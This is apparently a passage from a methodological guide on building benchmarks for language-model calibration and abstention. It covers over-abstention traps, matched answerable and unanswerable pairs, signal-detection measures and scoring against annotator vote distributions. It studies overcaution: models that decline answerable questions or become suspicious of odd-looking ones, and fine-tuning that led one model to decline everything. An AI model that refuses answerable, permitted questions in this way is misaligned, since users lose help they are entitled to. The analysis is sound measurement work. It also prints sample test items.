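| Odd but true premise | Which city hosted the Olympic tug of war in 1920? | Antwerp |
| Obscure subject, easy question | On which continent is the Lithuanian village of Margionys? | Europe |
| Resemblance to a known trick | A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. The captain bought it on his 30th birthday, exactly 12 years ago. How old is he? | 42 |
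| Prediction that is close to certain | Will anyone run a marathon in under 90 minutes next year? | No |

Trivia collections are a good source of odd but true premises. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) includes the tug-of-war fact in a list of trivia statements, along with the fact that horses can't vomit. The village question can be answered from the name of the country alone. The ship item imitates an old, unanswerable puzzle that lists the animals on board and then asks for the captain's age, but the item's second sentence gives the age. The marathon question has no settled answer yet, but a model that declines to answer it, or gives "no" a probability of 50%, is far too cautious.

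A passage can also create an over-abstention trap if it contradicts what the model has learned. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to answer only from a given passage. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B declined 14% of the questions when the passage contained the true answer and 46% when it contained a counterfactual one. The rate was higher with counterfactual answers for 38 of the 39 model versions they tested, though the difference was usually smaller.

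### Why ordinary answerable questions are not enough

Ordinary questions reveal when a model declines everything, but they can't reveal when it declines only questions that look odd. Suppose a benchmark has 100 false-premise questions and 100 ordinary ones. A model that declines every odd-looking question scores 100% on both halves. If the designer replaces the ordinary questions with odd-looking but answerable ones, the same model declines them all, and its average falls to 50%.

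*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a language model running on the user's own device abstained on only 30.9% of 110 false-premise questions. The model also refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions, so it was not cautious in general. If a later version declined 90% of the false-premise questions and still answered the controls, the improvement would be hard to interpret unless some of the controls looked as strange as the false-premise questions. Otherwise, the model might only have learned to decline strange-looking questions.

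Training can make models cautious in general. Wen, Yao and colleagues' survey of abstention research, *Know Your Limits*, cites two studies in which fine-tuning models to abstain led to more incorrect refusals. Arora and colleagues saw one maths model learn to decline everything, and then saw a similar collapse in a maze task. A small neural network always retreated to a safe square instead of looking for the goal when the reward for retreating was 0.3 or more, but almost never retreated when the reward was 0.1.

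### Matched pairs

The strongest form of the test is a matched pair of questions that differ only in the detail that makes one answerable and the other not. Changing 1920 to 1960 in the tug-of-war question gives it a false premise, because the 1960 Rome Games no longer included the event. If a model answers the 1920 version and declines the 1960 version, neither the subject nor the style of the question can explain the difference.

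A model could still learn that tug of war goes with early dates. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, avoid this kind of shortcut with groups of four questions. They ask whether it is wise to use a humidifier or a dehumidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Each tool is right in one room and wrong in the other, and all four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do and what the rooms need. The Olympic question also works as a group of four, because basketball joined the Games after 1920:

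| | 1920 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Tug of war | Antwerp | No such event |
| Basketball | No such event | Rome |

Neither the sport nor the year alone now shows whether the question has an answer.

Designers usually count a pair as correct only if the model responds correctly to both items. A model that always answers or always declines then scores 0%. A model that declines at random with probability $a$ gets both items right with probability $a(1-a)$, which is at most 25%.

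*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each of its 263 pairs consists of a task the agent should complete and a version it should decline, for example because two records now contradict each other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. But Gemini successfully completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have and correctly declined 65.4% of the others, while Claude completed 76.5% and declined 79.0%.

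Zhang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they gave models the same question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with an edited passage that didn't.

| Model | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered | Right decision on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 48% | 12% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 4% | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 8% | 34% | 60% |
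| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 9% | 17% | 75% |

The first two models have almost the same pair score but make opposite errors, so a benchmark should publish both error rates beside the pair score. Most of the models tended to answer rather than abstain. With reasoning turned on, ten of the twelve models tested both ways answered a larger share of the unanswerable questions, although Qwen3.5-9B's share fell from 32% to 17%.

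Deleting the evidence from a passage doesn't always make a question unanswerable, because the model may remember the answer. Zhang and colleagues count an answer from memory as an error, since their instructions allow only the passage. Without that instruction, a confident right answer from memory would be good calibration. A designer can find such items by asking the model the question without the passage.

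They also found that the answerable and unanswerable examples in a training set need to come from the same source. When the two kinds came from different data sets, models could learn to recognise the data set instead of checking whether the passage had enough information to answer the question. A benchmark that mixed sources in this way would reward that shortcut.

Pairs can also show whether a model catches faulty premises only because it is suspicious of every request. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, in which one request was sound and the other had a faulty premise. The models wrongly criticised only 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%), but they noticed only 49.45% of the faulty premises. They handled both requests correctly in 49.05% of the pairs, so general suspicion can explain very few of the faults they noticed.

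### ArcticAbstain

ArcticAbstain, the benchmark described in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, changes the answer options instead of the question. Its 194 questions come from primary research on the Arctic. For each paper, one language model extracted the main finding, another wrote a question about it, and a third tried to reconstruct the answer from the evidence without seeing the proposed answer. The benchmark includes a wrong option only if the source contradicts it, because a claim that a paper doesn't mention may still be true.

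Each question has two versions. The first offers the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The second replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times, which gave 9,312 responses.

When the right answer was present, abstention ranged from 0.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 63.0% for its newer model Astra. Removing the right answer made all eight models abstain more often, by an average of 5.05 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, the increase was statistically significant only for Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

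The benchmark's summary scores reward abstention despite the paired design, because they count each response separately instead of scoring pairs. A model that always abstained would be right on half the items, which is better than seven of the eight models did. Its F1 score for abstention would be 0.67, compared with 0.62 for Astra, the best of the eight.

### Separating caution from sensitivity

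Changes in percentage points are hard to compare when one model abstains on 6% of items and another on 63%. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of human perception, separates a model's general tendency to abstain from its sensitivity to whether the right answer is missing. It assumes that each item produces some doubt and that the model abstains when the doubt exceeds a fixed cut-off. Doubt varies between items, following one bell curve when the right answer is present and another when it is missing.

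Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. If $H$ is the share of abstentions when the right answer is missing and $F$ is the share when it is present, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. For Astra, which abstained on 63.0% of items with the right answer present and 74.1% with it missing,

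$$d'=z(0.741)-z(0.630)\approx 0.646-0.332\approx 0.31$$

Its criterion is about −0.49, which is negative because it abstains readily. Its d′ of 0.31 is small, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.59 for telling the two kinds of item apart.

The last two columns of the next table follow from the published abstention rates.

| Model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer missing | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
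| Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 0.31 | −0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 0.19 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.77 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.00 | 2.64 |

Astra's increase of 11.1 points is almost three times Gemini 3.8 Flash's 3.9, but their sensitivities are similar. The two models differ mainly in how readily they abstain.

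Sol and Terra have the highest d′, but this is weak evidence that they are the most sensitive. Terra never abstained when the right answer was present, so its d′ can't be calculated without a correction, because $z(0)$ is minus infinity. For both models, the table adds 0.5 to the number of abstentions and 1 to the number of responses, a correction described in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026). Terra's d′ of 1.00 depends on about nine abstentions in 582 responses. Terra also chose correctly between answering and abstaining less often than Astra did (50.8% of all items, compared with 55.6%). Designers shouldn't use d′ to rank models that almost never abstain.

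The formula also assumes that both bell curves have the same width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that confidence ratings give more information than a single choice, because each confidence level can serve as a separate cut-off. A designer could ask the model how likely one of the options is to be right and calculate AUROC from the replies, without assuming anything about the curves.

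Liu, Zhang and colleagues used the same analysis on their agents. Sensitivity ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the models differed in more than caution. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar sensitivities (1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 was much more inclined to act. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while sensitivity barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), so the newer model was more willing to act but hardly better at telling when it should.

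Criteria can't be compared across benchmarks because, as Dong and colleagues point out, they depend on each benchmark's mix of items. A criterion can also reflect a bias toward a particular word. When Dong and colleagues reversed some of their yes/no questions so that "no" meant acting, they found that four of 16 models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because of a bias toward answering "no". ArcticAbstain used only one wording for its abstention option, so its results may reflect a similar bias.

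### When a "false abstention" is justified

ArcticAbstain labels every abstention false if the right answer is among the options. Nguyen and colleagues also use a fixed label for each question, even general-knowledge questions that a model has to answer from memory. But Wen and colleagues list a model's lack of knowledge as a separate reason to abstain. A model that can't tell which of four Arctic findings is true may be right to decline when errors have serious consequences.

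The published scores imply that when the right answer was present, about 92% of the answers Astra gave were correct, compared with about 58% for Sol, which almost never abstained. If Astra had been forced to answer every question and had also got 58% right overall, it would have been right on only about 38% of the questions it declined. In that case, most of its abstentions could be justified with a confidence threshold of 50%. The benchmark never required Astra to answer the questions it declined, so its actual accuracy on them is unknown.

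More direct evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who used AIME, an American maths competition in which every problem has an answer, to test a maths model trained with their own method. The model's error rate was 79.1% when it was told to always attempt an answer and 8.9% under the most cautious instruction, while its share of right answers fell by only 3.1 points. It therefore declined about 73 more problems in every 100, only about three of which it would otherwise have solved. A benchmark that gives every problem a fixed "answerable" label would count all 73 as over-abstention.

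Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain Astra's low sensitivity, though. When the right answer was present, Astra chose it on about 34% of the items and a wrong one on about 3%. When the right answer was missing, it chose a wrong one on about 26%, so it seems to have switched to a wrong option on roughly two thirds of the items it had answered correctly. It may often choose the best available option without high confidence that it is right. Some of the "wrong" options may also be defensible, since no Arctic scientist checked the questions.

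### Setting the labels for each model

Designers can use repeated guessing to distinguish justified abstentions from excessive ones. They have each model answer every item several times without the option to abstain, then label the item "answer" for that model if its success rate is above the confidence threshold and "abstain" otherwise.

For example, a model might abstain on 60 of 100 answerable items. Repeated sampling shows that its success rate is above the threshold on 12 of those 60 and on 36 of the 40 it answered. The model could therefore answer 48 items reliably enough, and it declined 12 of them. Its over-abstention rate is 25%, compared with 60% if every abstention were counted as an error. It also answered four items that it should have declined.

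*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses less compute by running a second pass that forces the model to answer only the questions it refused the first time. A single forced answer can't distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. With 20 samples and a threshold of 50%, an item with a true success rate of 70% is mislabeled about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 55% about 41% of the time.

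Wrong labels near the threshold matter little, because answering and abstaining have almost the same expected score there. If a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining scores 0, declining an item with a 55% success rate lowers the expected score by 0.1 points, while declining one with a 95% success rate lowers it by 0.9. A designer can add up these expected losses instead of counting over-abstentions.

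Liu, Zhang and colleagues approximated per-model labels by reporting, in addition to the pair score, how often a model correctly declined one task in a pair when it had completed the other. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.7%, although their pair scores were almost equal. But one attempt is an unreliable sign of what a model can do. Over three runs, GPT-5.5's result changed on 9.6% of the tasks it should have completed, and Kimi K2.5's on 23.2%.

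Even many samples can't show why a model fails. A model that repeats one misconception in all 20 samples gets the same "abstain" label as a model that guesses differently each time, although the first model may have no sign that it is wrong. The designer should report the two cases separately and recheck the answer key whenever a model keeps giving the same "wrong" answer, because the key may be wrong.

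The method also takes a lot of compute. Twenty samples per question from each of eight models would add 31,040 responses for ArcticAbstain's 194 questions, more than three times as many as in the original experiment, and every new model version would need its own set.

Scores also become harder to compare, because each model should answer a different set of items. A strong model might have 150 such items, including many difficult ones, and a weak model only 50 easy ones. If both decline 10% of their items, they aren't necessarily equally cautious. Comparing them on the items both can answer is fairer but leaves out the difficult items that only the strong model can answer.

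A designer can avoid fixed labels by comparing a model's abstentions with its own confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) measured confidence as the probability that open models assigned to their answers being true. On average, the models withheld more right answers than they would have if they had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest probability, though the result varied widely between models and reversed for some. The result also depended on how the researchers identified abstentions. The models declined in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies and only later in another 7.7%. For three models, including OLMo 2, nearly all abstentions came after the first sentence, so a grader that read only that sentence would have counted them as answers.

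## Ambiguous and contested claims

A question about an ambiguous claim may have no single right answer, because the claim's truth depends on an interpretation, a standard or a judgement that the question leaves open. Benchmark designers usually avoid such questions. SimpleQA's rules exclude them, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave every question in ConfidenceBench one correct option. But people often ask ambiguous questions. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) examined 14,042 questions typed into Google and found more than one plausible answer to about half of them.

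### Four cases

| Case | Example | A well-calibrated response |
|---|---|---|
| Several readings | When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. |
| Several right answers | Name one component of the fire triangle. | Oxygen. (Confidence: 99%) |
| Vague standard | Is Bonn a large city? | It has about 330,000 people. I'd guess that 60% of people would call that large. |
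| Contested claim | Did human hunters wipe out the mammoths? | Researchers disagree. Some blame hunting and others blame climate change. |

When a question has several readings, a model can answer each one or ask which the user means. Answering each one works for the film question because there are only two short answers. But "Who won?" could refer to any contest, so the model has to ask.

If the model answers only one reading, the right confidence depends on which answers the key accepts. Suppose the model is 80% sure that the user means the opening in cinemas and 90% sure of that date. The right confidence is 72% if the key accepts only the reading the user had in mind, and 90% if it accepts a correct answer to either reading. The item's instructions need to specify which rule applies.

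When a question has several right answers, a model need not be less confident in one because the others exist. Asked to name one element of the fire triangle, a model that knows all three can say "oxygen" with 99% confidence, even if it would say "heat" the next time.

People who agree on Bonn's population can still disagree about whether the city is large, because "large" has no fixed boundary. The dispute over whether hunting caused the mammoths' extinction is about what happened rather than what a word means. A model can estimate the probability that hunting was the cause, but a user who hears only that estimate won't learn that experts are divided.

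Some questions are both ambiguous and contested. The answer to "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" depends on evidence about learning and institutions, and also on what counts as dark. A designer who wants to test only one of these has to narrow the question, for example to whether fewer people in western Europe could read in 700 than in 400.

### Why a majority label fails

Suppose 100 annotators judge whether Bonn is a large city, and 60 say yes. One model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and another gives it 95%. The usual method scores both models against the majority answer, "yes". The alternative is to score them against the whole distribution, 60% yes and 40% no. Lower scores are better in every row.

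| Score | Model that says 60% | Model that says 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the majority label | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Brier score against the majority label | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Gap from the distribution | 0 | 0.35 |
| Average Brier score over the 100 votes | 0.24 | 0.3625 |

The last row gives each model's squared error averaged over all annotators. For the model that assigns 60%, this is $0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$, which comes entirely from the annotators' disagreement. The model that assigns 95% has an additional error of 0.1225, the square of the 0.35 difference between its probability and the annotators' 60%.

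The two keys are for different questions, though. If 60% of all people would call Bonn large, most people in a random group of 100 will say "yes" about 97% of the time. A model asked to predict the majority's verdict should therefore assign "yes" a probability of about 97%, and 60% would be underconfident. Scoring against the majority label is unfair only to a model that was estimating how many people would say yes. A designer can prevent the confusion by asking, "What percentage of people would call Bonn a large city?"

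*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed how much the choice of answer key matters on real data. It used ChaosNLI, in which annotators read a short description and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each of the dataset's 4,645 items has 100 votes. On about 1,500 of these items, the researchers compared RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with an "oracle", an imaginary model that reports the exact vote shares as its probabilities.

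| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle always picks the majority's answer, so its accuracy is 100%. Its average confidence is only 75%, the average share of votes for that answer. It is therefore worse calibrated than RoBERTa by ECE, even though its probabilities match the annotators' judgements exactly.

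The oracle's ECE would be much smaller on most question sets, because ChaosNLI contains only items on which at most three of five earlier annotators agreed. On a set where the most common answer received 95% of the votes on average, the oracle's ECE would be 0.05.

### Scoring against the distribution

Baan and colleagues propose three measures to replace ECE on such items. DistCE is the distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. For a model that gives option $k$ a probability of $f_k$ when a share $\pi_k$ of annotators chose it,

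$$\text{DistCE}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k|f_k-\pi_k|$$

DistCE is the most informative of the three measures. EntCE compares only how spread out the annotators' votes and the model's probabilities are, and RankCS measures how often the model ranks the options in the same order as the annotators. If the votes split 60/30/10 and the model's probabilities are 10/30/60, EntCE is zero because the spread is identical, but the order is reversed and DistCE is 0.5.

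Temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme, also looks less effective under DistCE. It reduced RoBERTa's ECE by almost 80% but its average DistCE by only about 15%. Scaling improved predictions on the worst items but worsened some that had matched the votes. To show what a good result looks like, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of each item's 100 votes at random and treated their shares as a model's predictions. The errors were far smaller than RoBERTa's, with or without scaling. This comparison slightly favours the human votes, since the 20 are among the 100 used as the key.

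A distribution based on a few votes is a poor answer key. If 60% of people would say yes, the standard error of the measured share is about 5 percentage points with 100 annotators, 22 with five and 28 with three. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), people rated the severity of cyberbullying comments. The distribution of two to four people's labels predicted another person's label with a Brier score of 0.61, while the models under test achieved 0.49 (lower is better). A model could be closer to the population's view than such an answer key is and still lose points for differing from it.

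With very few votes, DistCE can even reward overconfidence. Suppose each item has one vote and 60% of people would say yes. A model that reports a probability of $c$ for "yes" has an expected DistCE of

$$0.6(1-c)+0.4c=0.6-0.2c$$

This is lowest when $c$ is 100%. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because its expected value is lowest at 60% for any number of votes. A designer who can collect only one vote per item should therefore use the Brier score and average it over many items. The measured calibration will be noisy but fair, since about 60% of the keys for such items will be yes. This is no longer true if each key is the majority of several votes.

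### Does disagreement measure anything about truth?

Researchers once treated disagreement between annotators mostly as noise. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) traces how later studies attributed much of it to real differences in interpretation. Still, a claim that gets 60 yes votes out of 100 isn't necessarily 60% likely to be true, because votes may reflect opinion or carelessness.

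This objection is correct for ordinary facts. Most people wrongly think that New York is farther north than Rome, so scoring against the distribution of their answers would penalise a model for answering correctly. The vote share is a better answer key when a claim depends on a vague word. Once we know Bonn's population, whether the city is "large" depends on how people use the word, and their votes are direct evidence of that.

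Contested claims fall between these cases. If specialists split evenly on whether hunting caused the mammoths' extinction, their votes show the state of expert opinion and are also evidence about what happened. But a model that has weighed the same research might reasonably give hunting a probability of 70%, and scoring that number against the 50/50 split would treat a difference of opinion as a calibration error. A designer can instead ask the model what share of specialists would accept the claim, and use the votes to score only that estimate.

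Carelessness is easier to test for. In ChaosNLI, annotators judged the statement "The woman is sewing" against a description of an elderly woman who "crafts a design on a loom". They split 35/31/34 between correct, neither and incorrect, and random clicking would produce a similar split. But all 100 annotators agreed on some other items, so most of them must have been paying attention. On a yes/no item with an obvious answer, about 80% of annotators would have to click at random to produce a 60/40 split. Mixing obvious items in with the others will reveal carelessness on that scale.

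The loom result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Under the instructions, annotators who felt uncertain had to choose the best category anyway. The even split could therefore come from three groups with firm views or from 100 people who were all unsure. Asking each annotator for a probability would distinguish these cases.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides further evidence that carelessness is not the main cause. The researchers held out one of three human coders at a time and compared that person's labels with those of 13 models. In the studies with more reliable coding, agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. If the human coders had only made random slips, the held-out person would have agreed with the models about equally often on both kinds of text.

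This doesn't prove that the texts lack a right answer, because difficult texts would produce the same pattern. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority answer was. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find items that need attention, but somebody still has to check whether they are ambiguous or just hard.

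### Telling error from real disagreement

The simplest way to check whether annotators are guessing or hold settled views is to ask them the same question again a few weeks later. If 60% say yes because each person is guessing afresh with a 60% chance of yes, only about $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ will give the same answer again. If the split comes from two groups with settled views, nearly everyone will. Stable answers can still be wrong, since people also repeat their misconceptions.

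A second group of people can also check the first group's work. Two AmbigQA annotators separately listed all the answers they could find to each development and test question. Their lists matched exactly for only 37% of questions, but the checkers accepted all the annotations for 76%. Most of the accepted differences must have arisen because one annotator missed an answer or worded it differently, so counting them as disagreement would be a mistake.

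Annotators' stated reasons can help show why they disagree. If one annotator rejects "sewing" because a loom is for weaving, and another accepts it because sewing and weaving are both textile crafts, they are applying different standards. If a third accepts it because they think a loom is a kind of sewing machine, that vote is an error, and the designer can remove it. The designer should apply the same test to votes on both sides, or the distribution of votes will shift towards the designer's own view.

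Contested claims need a panel of specialists who vote, read each other's reasons and vote again. If the panel then agrees, their first disagreement probably came from an oversight or missing information. If the panel is still divided, the designer can record the final split and the main arguments. Social pressure can also produce agreement, so the second vote should be anonymous.

A single distribution may hide differences between groups. If 90% of people from small towns and 30% of people from big cities call Bonn large, an equal mixture gives 60%, which describes neither group. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one population's judgements aren't universally correct. The benchmark should therefore state who the annotators were and ask the model about that population. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* found that prompts describing individual experts changed the models' labels relatively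 little, while labels varied much more between models from different companies. This suggests that the designer can't save money by having one model imitate a varied panel.

### AmbigQA and the problem of several readings

To build AmbigQA, annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question, then rewrote the question to fit each one. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, the most common problem was an unclear event (39%). For example, a film's release could mean its premiere or its opening in cinemas. Others involved an unclear property (27%) or an unclear person or thing (23%), such as "Clay Matthews", the name of both a father and a son who played American football.

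Many of these ambiguities become apparent only after some research. Annotators found several answers to 47% of the training questions when one person searched. When two people searched and a third checked, they found several answers to 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions, although the test set also contains more difficult questions. An answer key compiled by one person will therefore tend to be incomplete.

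AmbigQA requires a model to list the possible answers and rewrite the question to match each one. The model doesn't have to state its confidence, and all the readings are treated as equally plausible. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) estimated how likely each reading was by counting the answers the original annotators had given before anyone asked them to look for ambiguity. If four of five people gave the cinema date and one gave the premiere, the readings would get weights of 80% and 20%. These weights are rough because they come from so few people.

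Unnoticed ambiguity can also affect benchmarks that are supposed to have one answer per question. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) had a language model label the questions in TriviaQA, and it labelled about 16% as ambiguous. Suppose 160 of 1,000 questions have two equally likely readings, but the answer key covers only one. A model that picks a reading at random and answers correctly under that reading 90% of the time will, on average, be marked correct on 756 of the 840 clear questions and 72 of the 160 ambiguous ones. If it reports 90% confidence throughout, it will look about 7 percentage points overconfident.

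Models often show no doubt about which meaning of an ambiguous question is intended. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that, across five models, uncertainty predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. In one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the usual measures of uncertainty barely distinguished ambiguous AmbigQA questions from clear ones, with AUROCs of about 0.54. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.73, so the activations contained some information about ambiguity that the model's answers didn't reveal.

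### MAQA and the problem of several right answers

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) removed ambiguous wording from *MAQA* and kept only questions with several right answers. The 2,042 questions ask for complete lists, such as all the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Of these, 642 are about general knowledge, 400 are about mathematics and 1,000 require common-sense reasoning. The table gives average AUROCs for the general knowledge questions. The first two rows cover five models and the other two a different group of six, so the useful comparison is across each row.

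| Confidence measure | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across five responses | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Spread of the probabilities for the next piece of text | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Highest probability for the next piece of text | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The more right answers a question had, the less probability the models gave to any one of them, although the combined probability of the top five answers stayed about the same. Measuring only the top answer's probability therefore makes a model seem ignorant when it is choosing between right answers. The questions with one right answer came from other data sets, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the decline.

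*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison by rewriting MAQA questions in three ways. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks a key detail, so the right response is to ask for clarification. The researchers made 539 groups of three and tested 16 confidence measures on five non-reasoning models. Their score measures how much accuracy improves when the evaluator withholds the least confident answers. It is 1 when answers are ranked perfectly by confidence and 0 when they are ranked at random.

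| Confidence measure | One right answer | Any of several right answers | One-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement across responses | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

All 16 measures got worse both when a question had several equally good answers and when it was ambiguous, but for opposite reasons. A model may give each of four equally good answers a probability of 25%, which is too low. When a question is ambiguous, the model tends to settle on one reading and repeat it, so its confidence is too high. The models had no explicit instruction to ask for clarification, and they almost never did.

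Agreement among repeated answers was a good measure of confidence in MAQA but not here, probably in large part because the questions took a different form. A model that knows both factions in the English Civil War will give the same list every time if asked for both, but if asked for one, it may alternate between them and appear unsure. Evaluators who measure confidence by agreement should therefore ask for complete lists.

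The drop in stated confidence varied between models. GPT-4.1 still did well when several answers were right, while Llama 3.3 70B did very badly. Some models may state lower confidence because other answers are also right. A designer can test this with a prompt that defines confidence as the chance that the answer is acceptable.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) gave each right answer a probability based on how often it appeared together with the subject of the question in a collection of texts. When the question asked for one component of the fire triangle, the counts were 32 for fuel, 31 for heat and 25 for oxygen, so the answer key was 36%, 35% and 29%. They found that existing uncertainty measures were little better than chance at detecting how far models were from such keys.

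A model's probabilities alone provably cannot show whether its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from real variation in the answers. If a model splits its probability 60/40 between two answers, it may have matched the true distribution, or there may be one right answer that it failed to identify. An evaluator needs an answer key to distinguish the two cases.

The frequency of each answer in text is a questionable answer key for a question such as "Name one part of the fire triangle." Fuel, heat and oxygen are all correct, so a model that always says "oxygen" makes no mistakes. Yet its measured error is infinite because it gives the other two answers no probability. The score measures how closely a model's choices match how often writers mention each answer. Matching those frequencies may matter for a question such as which medicine to take for type 2 diabetes, where some answers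 suit more patients than others, but even there the most frequently mentioned medicine isn't always the most suitable.

### Scoring clarification and reports of disagreement

A benchmark can score clarifying questions if it specifies what the model should ask. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question that a language model drafted and people revised where necessary. A model has to detect the ambiguity, ask about it and then answer using the reply.

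*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates obviously incomplete questions, such as "Who won?", from those that look complete to someone who doesn't know the subject, such as a question about Clay Matthews, a name shared by two players. Only the second kind counts towards its score for clarifying questions. The only possible reply to "Who won?" is a general request for more detail, which a model could make in response to any question without understanding it. A good reply about Clay Matthews names both players and asks which one the user means, which shows that the model knows about the ambiguity.

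Contested claims have had less attention. NCQA, one of the sets that Staliūnaitė and colleagues used, contains 434 yes/no questions from fact-checking sources whose evidence conflicts. The answer key for the question about the Dark Ages, for example, lists both "yes" and "no". The researchers scored each answer by its best match with any entry in the key, so a flat "yes" and a flat "no" would both count as right, and a model would lose no credit for leaving out the dispute. A better grading rule would require the response to say that informed people disagree and to give the main argument on each side.

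Such a test also needs claims that people loudly dispute but the evidence settles, such as the claim that astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. These claims are the counterpart to over-abstention traps, and "experts disagree" is the wrong reply to them.

### When these items need their own score

Questions with several right answers can stay in the main calibration score if the answer key lists all of them and confidence means the probability that the model's answer is acceptable. Every answer is then either right or wrong, and AUROC measures discrimination as usual. If the key may be incomplete, people should check the answers it rejects before counting them as errors.

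The other cases mostly test whether the model notices ambiguity, rather than its calibration. A model that asks which Harry Potter date the user wants has noticed two readings, but it may know both dates. Benchmarks should score these questions separately, preferably using matched pairs of clear and ambiguous versions. The model should answer the clear version, and either ask what the user means by the ambiguous one or list its readings.

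Claims with vague standards test how well a model predicts people's judgements. AUROC doesn't apply when the answer key is a distribution, because no answer is simply right or wrong. The nearest equivalent is to check whether the model's estimates rise and fall with the vote shares. If the share of yes votes averages 50% and has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the items, a model that always says 50% will have an average squared error of 0.04. A model has to have a lower error than that to show that it can tell the items apart.

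Describing expert disagreement accurately is a different ability from estimating how reliable one's own answers are. A model could describe every scientific dispute correctly and still assign 95% confidence to wrong dates. Benchmark designers should therefore report results on contested claims separately and exclude them from expected calibration error (ECE).

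## Comparing the designs and assembling a test

Two designs test discrimination best. Answerable questions of graded difficulty show whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, provided the evaluator scores each level of difficulty separately. Matched pairs show whether a model can tell a question that has an answer from a similar one that doesn't. A model can do well on most of the other designs by following a simple rule, such as always answering, always declining or always reporting 60% confidence.

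| Design | What it measures | Simple strategy that scores well | What the answer key costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Calibration on a named population of questions | Always say 60%, if 60% of the answers are right (ECE is then zero) | Low for short facts, high for explanations and advice |
| Adversarially filtered items | Confidence in answers that are mostly wrong | Always decline, or always say 5% | As for a random sample, plus a second check, because the filter collects faulty keys |
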